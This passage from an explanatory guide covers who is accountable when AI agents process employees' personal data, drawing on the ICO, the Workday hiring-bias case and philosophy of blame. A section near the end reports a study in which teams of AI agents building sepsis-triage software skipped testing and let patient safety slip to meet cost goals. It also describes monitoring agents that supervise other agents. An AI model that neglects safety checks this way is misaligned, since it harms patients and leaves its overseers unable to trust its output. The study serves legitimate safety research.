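Suppose the supplier's default settings let the agent search every mailbox, remember details from one request while working on the next, and send foreign-language documents to an outside translation service. If the employer can't change these settings, the supplier has a lot of influence over how people's data is used and may be a controller for that processing. It would then need its own legal basis and would have to answer people's requests about their data itself. The employer would still be accountable, since it chose to use the agent for its own purposes.

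The two might be joint controllers. The ICO explained in its earlier work on generative AI that joint controllers don't necessarily bear equal responsibility, but must clearly set out who does what. That is difficult if, as TLT explains, a company's influence over the processing can change between workflows. National Law Review asks how a controller can comply if it has no real control over how an agent collects and uses data. It is safest not to give personal data to an agent that nobody in the organisation can restrict.

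None of this is binding yet. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document that sets out the ICO's current reading of the law and asks for evidence on each theme. Before the guidance arrives, an employer can list every setting that affects personal data, along with who chose it and who can change it. The employer can then ask its lawyers about the settings that only the supplier can change.

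### A supplier as the employer's agent

In the United States, the main case about suppliers is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday, but not the employers that had used its system and rejected him, by his count, between 80 and 100 times.

Federal discrimination law mostly applies to employers, but it also covers their agents, meaning those who act on their behalf. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the software company Workday could be the employers' agent, though it wasn't an employment agency. Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed* explains that the plaintiffs plausibly claimed that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision the software automated. Lin dismissed the claim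 that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

The case has grown since then:

- In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so.
- In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed for people who live elsewhere and applied for jobs elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs say the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California.
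- On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, as Hoff (2026), in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, reports.
- A hearing is due in March 2027.

Lin has not decided whether the software discriminated. Workday denies it and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says its customers decide whether to turn on each of the three disputed features and how to configure them. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports Workday's claim that most customers have never used the feature that compares a candidate's skills with the job advertisement. If that is right, the applicants may have too little in common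 to sue as a group, but an individual applicant's claim could still succeed.

ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes a Workday spokesperson saying that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". An employer that uses Workday therefore contradicts its supplier if it tells a rejected applicant "the system decided". If it says its recruiters decided, it must be able to prove that they did.

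If the plaintiffs win, suppliers will be liable as well as employers. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Named owners and a register of agents

The law makes the organisation answerable, but someone inside it has to do the work this involves. The ICO's suggestion that each agent should have a registered owner partly solves this. The owner needs to be one person with a deputy, because a committee can't decide at short notice whether to restart an agent. The owner also needs the authority to change the agent's permissions, because an HR manager who has to wait three weeks for the IT department to make each change can't properly control the agent.

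A useful register lists each agent's purpose, owner, permissions, model version, supplier and date of last test. The ICO also wants organisations to have a clear way to tell when an agent is operating, so each agent should have its own account. If an agent sends 9,500 rejections through a recruiter's login, the log will attribute them to the recruiter.

Registers go out of date quickly. Someone in HR may connect an agent to the recruitment mailbox for a trial and then leave the company while the agent keeps running. IT can prevent this by setting agents' accounts to expire after a fixed period, such as six months, and renewing an account only if the current owner confirms what the agent is for. The same check should run automatically whenever an owner leaves or changes jobs.

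### Why the DPO should not own the agent

Making the DPO an agent's owner creates a conflict of interest, though companies often want to do so because the DPO knows the law best. The GDPR requires a DPO to report to the highest level of management. It also forbids the company to tell the DPO how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The DPO may have other work, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in the X-FAB Dresden case that this work can't include deciding the purposes and means of processing personal data. An agent's owner makes such decisions when choosing which mailboxes the agent may search.

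In a small company, the data protection officer (DPO) may also be the only person who understands access requests well enough to approve the replies. A DPO who approves them would be monitoring their own decisions. A better arrangement is for someone else to approve the replies and ask the DPO for advice on difficult ones. If that person doesn't follow the advice, they should write down why.

Some of the DPO's work could go to an agent. *Agentic AI* (Gillham and Luo, 2026) mentions "agentic AI DPO agents" as a way to reduce risk. Software can reasonably keep the record of processing up to date, draft risk assessments, and search logs for unusual access.

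An AI system can't be the data protection officer (DPO). The GDPR requires the DPO to be a member of staff or work under a service contract, and software can't enter an employment or service contract. An even bigger obstacle is that the GDPR bars the company from instructing the DPO on how to do the job, while an AI system works by following instructions. If the company can edit the prompt of its "DPO agent", it can stop the agent from raising an unwelcome problem, and nobody outside would know. A human DPO who uses such a tool should control its settings and remain free to disagree with it.

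### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame.

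One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had misled them. The light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve had stayed open.

If a log records that reviewer R07 clicked "approve", an investigator may take this as proof that R07 examined the case. But if R07 had 23 seconds for each application and no power to change the shortlist, the approval shows little except that the employer needed someone to name as the approver. The log entry also omits the system's designers and the manager who set the workload.

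Reviewers can still be at fault, for example if they have an hour to spare but approve a reply without opening the attachments. Before blaming a reviewer, an employer should find out whether they had the time, evidence and authority to prevent the mistake. Someone other than the agent's owner should decide this, since the owner may have caused the problem by setting the workload.

The *juris* judgment removes one incentive for scapegoating, because blaming R07 doesn't reduce what the company owes the colleague, but the judgment doesn't protect R07's job or career. A company can help by recording the workload and the staffing decision alongside the approvals, so that an investigator sees all three.

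### Is there a responsibility gap?

Elish was worried that blame would land on the wrong person. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that, with machines that learn, there may be no right person to blame. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning system will do in a particular case.
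3. The system itself isn't the kind of thing that can be to blame.
4. Therefore, when such a system causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

Requiring people to foresee the exact event is too strict. They are ordinarily to blame for carelessness if they could have foreseen the kind of harm. An employer doesn't know which CVs its software will misread, but it knows that the software will misread some. If a sample suggests that 2% of 9,500 rejections are wrong and the employer carries on, it has accepted about 190 unfair rejections.

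The claim about control also overlooks choices that people make before the system runs, such as which tool to use, what permissions to give it and how many reviewers to assign. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that responsibility stays with people in such cases because they are in charge of their collaboration with the machine. This argument works well for an employer that installed an untested tool, but less well when the developer didn't know how employers would use the model, the manager didn't know its weaknesses, and the recruiter knew both but had no authority. Each of them lacked either the knowledge or the authority that blame seems to require.

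Few philosophers think today's AI systems can be to blame in the ordinary sense. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that artificial agents can be morally accountable without being responsible, and that possible responses to harm include modifying or deleting them. This may help prevent further mistakes, but deleting a model doesn't give a rejected job applicant an interview or a sincere apology.

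Even if the conclusion is sometimes true, it concerns only blame. A company can owe someone an explanation and compensation even when none of its staff was to blame, so the law covers much of the gap, although article 82 exempts a controller that proves it wasn't responsible. John Danaher, another philosopher, calls what remains a "retribution gap". People want to punish someone for a serious harm but no suitable person exists, which makes a scapegoat more likely.

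In large organisations, so many people can contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it existed long before AI. The usual remedy is to assign responsibility in advance, so that one person has the knowledge and authority that the others lack.

### When AI supervises AI

The same problem appears when AI agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose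 between safety and cost.

Teams of AI agents chose safety less often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

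In the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Much of this gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The link was much weaker in the news task.

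The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager.

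All the agents were Claude models, and none of the tasks involved personnel files. The researchers used another Claude model to identify the behaviours in the transcripts. They told it how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgement, although it had to quote evidence. Still, a company could easily build a similar team to answer access requests, with separate agents for searching, sorting, redacting and drafting. Each agent might do its part correctly without any of them checking whether the finished reply revealed a colleague's personal information.

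The company could have another agent check the whole reply. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related suggestion from the ICO that organisations may need a separate monitoring system to read and interpret agents' logs and intervene if necessary. Such a system can miss the same errors as the agents it monitors, as AI graders do. Letting it block a reply but not release one is safer, because a false alarm causes only a short delay.

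An AI safety lead does part of the supervising, but it can't be accountable for the result. Adding another AI to watch it doesn't change that. A named person has to decide whether the supervision is good enough, and should first see how many planted errors the AI safety lead caught.

### Duties for one agent

The table shows how the company could allocate duties for the agent that prepares replies to access requests. Job titles will vary, and a small company may have to combine some roles, but the owner and the DPO should be different people.

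| Duty | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent's use, fund enough reviewers and accept the remaining risk | Operations director | Signed risk assessment, with the staffing decision |
| Set the agent's purpose and permissions; restart it after a stop | Privacy manager, as owner, with a named deputy | Register entry |
| Enforce the permissions and protect the log | IT security | Monthly access report |
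| Approve each reply | Privacy officer | Log of documents opened, changes and reasons |
| Decide what to do with legal advice in the files | Company lawyer | Short entry in the log |
| Stop the agent | Any reviewer, or the monitoring software | Time and reason |
| Sample finished cases | Internal audit | Every result, including the bad ones |
| Advise, and monitor compliance | DPO | Written advice, and reasons if the owner departs from it |
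| Handle breaches | Incident lead, with the DPO advising | Time of discovery and notification |
| Announce model changes, report breaches and supply logs | Supplier | Contract and dated notices |
| Answer to the people affected, the regulator and the courts; pay compensation | The company | All of the above |

A company can test this allocation with the colleague's medical note. The incident lead handles the breach, and the privacy manager stops the agent and has someone check earlier replies for the same mistake. The log shows that the privacy officer never opened the attachment, but that 40 replies were due that day, so the operations director has to explain the staffing. The supplier breached the contract by giving notice of the new model only after the change, so the company may recover part of its costs. The colleague can claim compensation from the company before these people agree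 on who was at fault.
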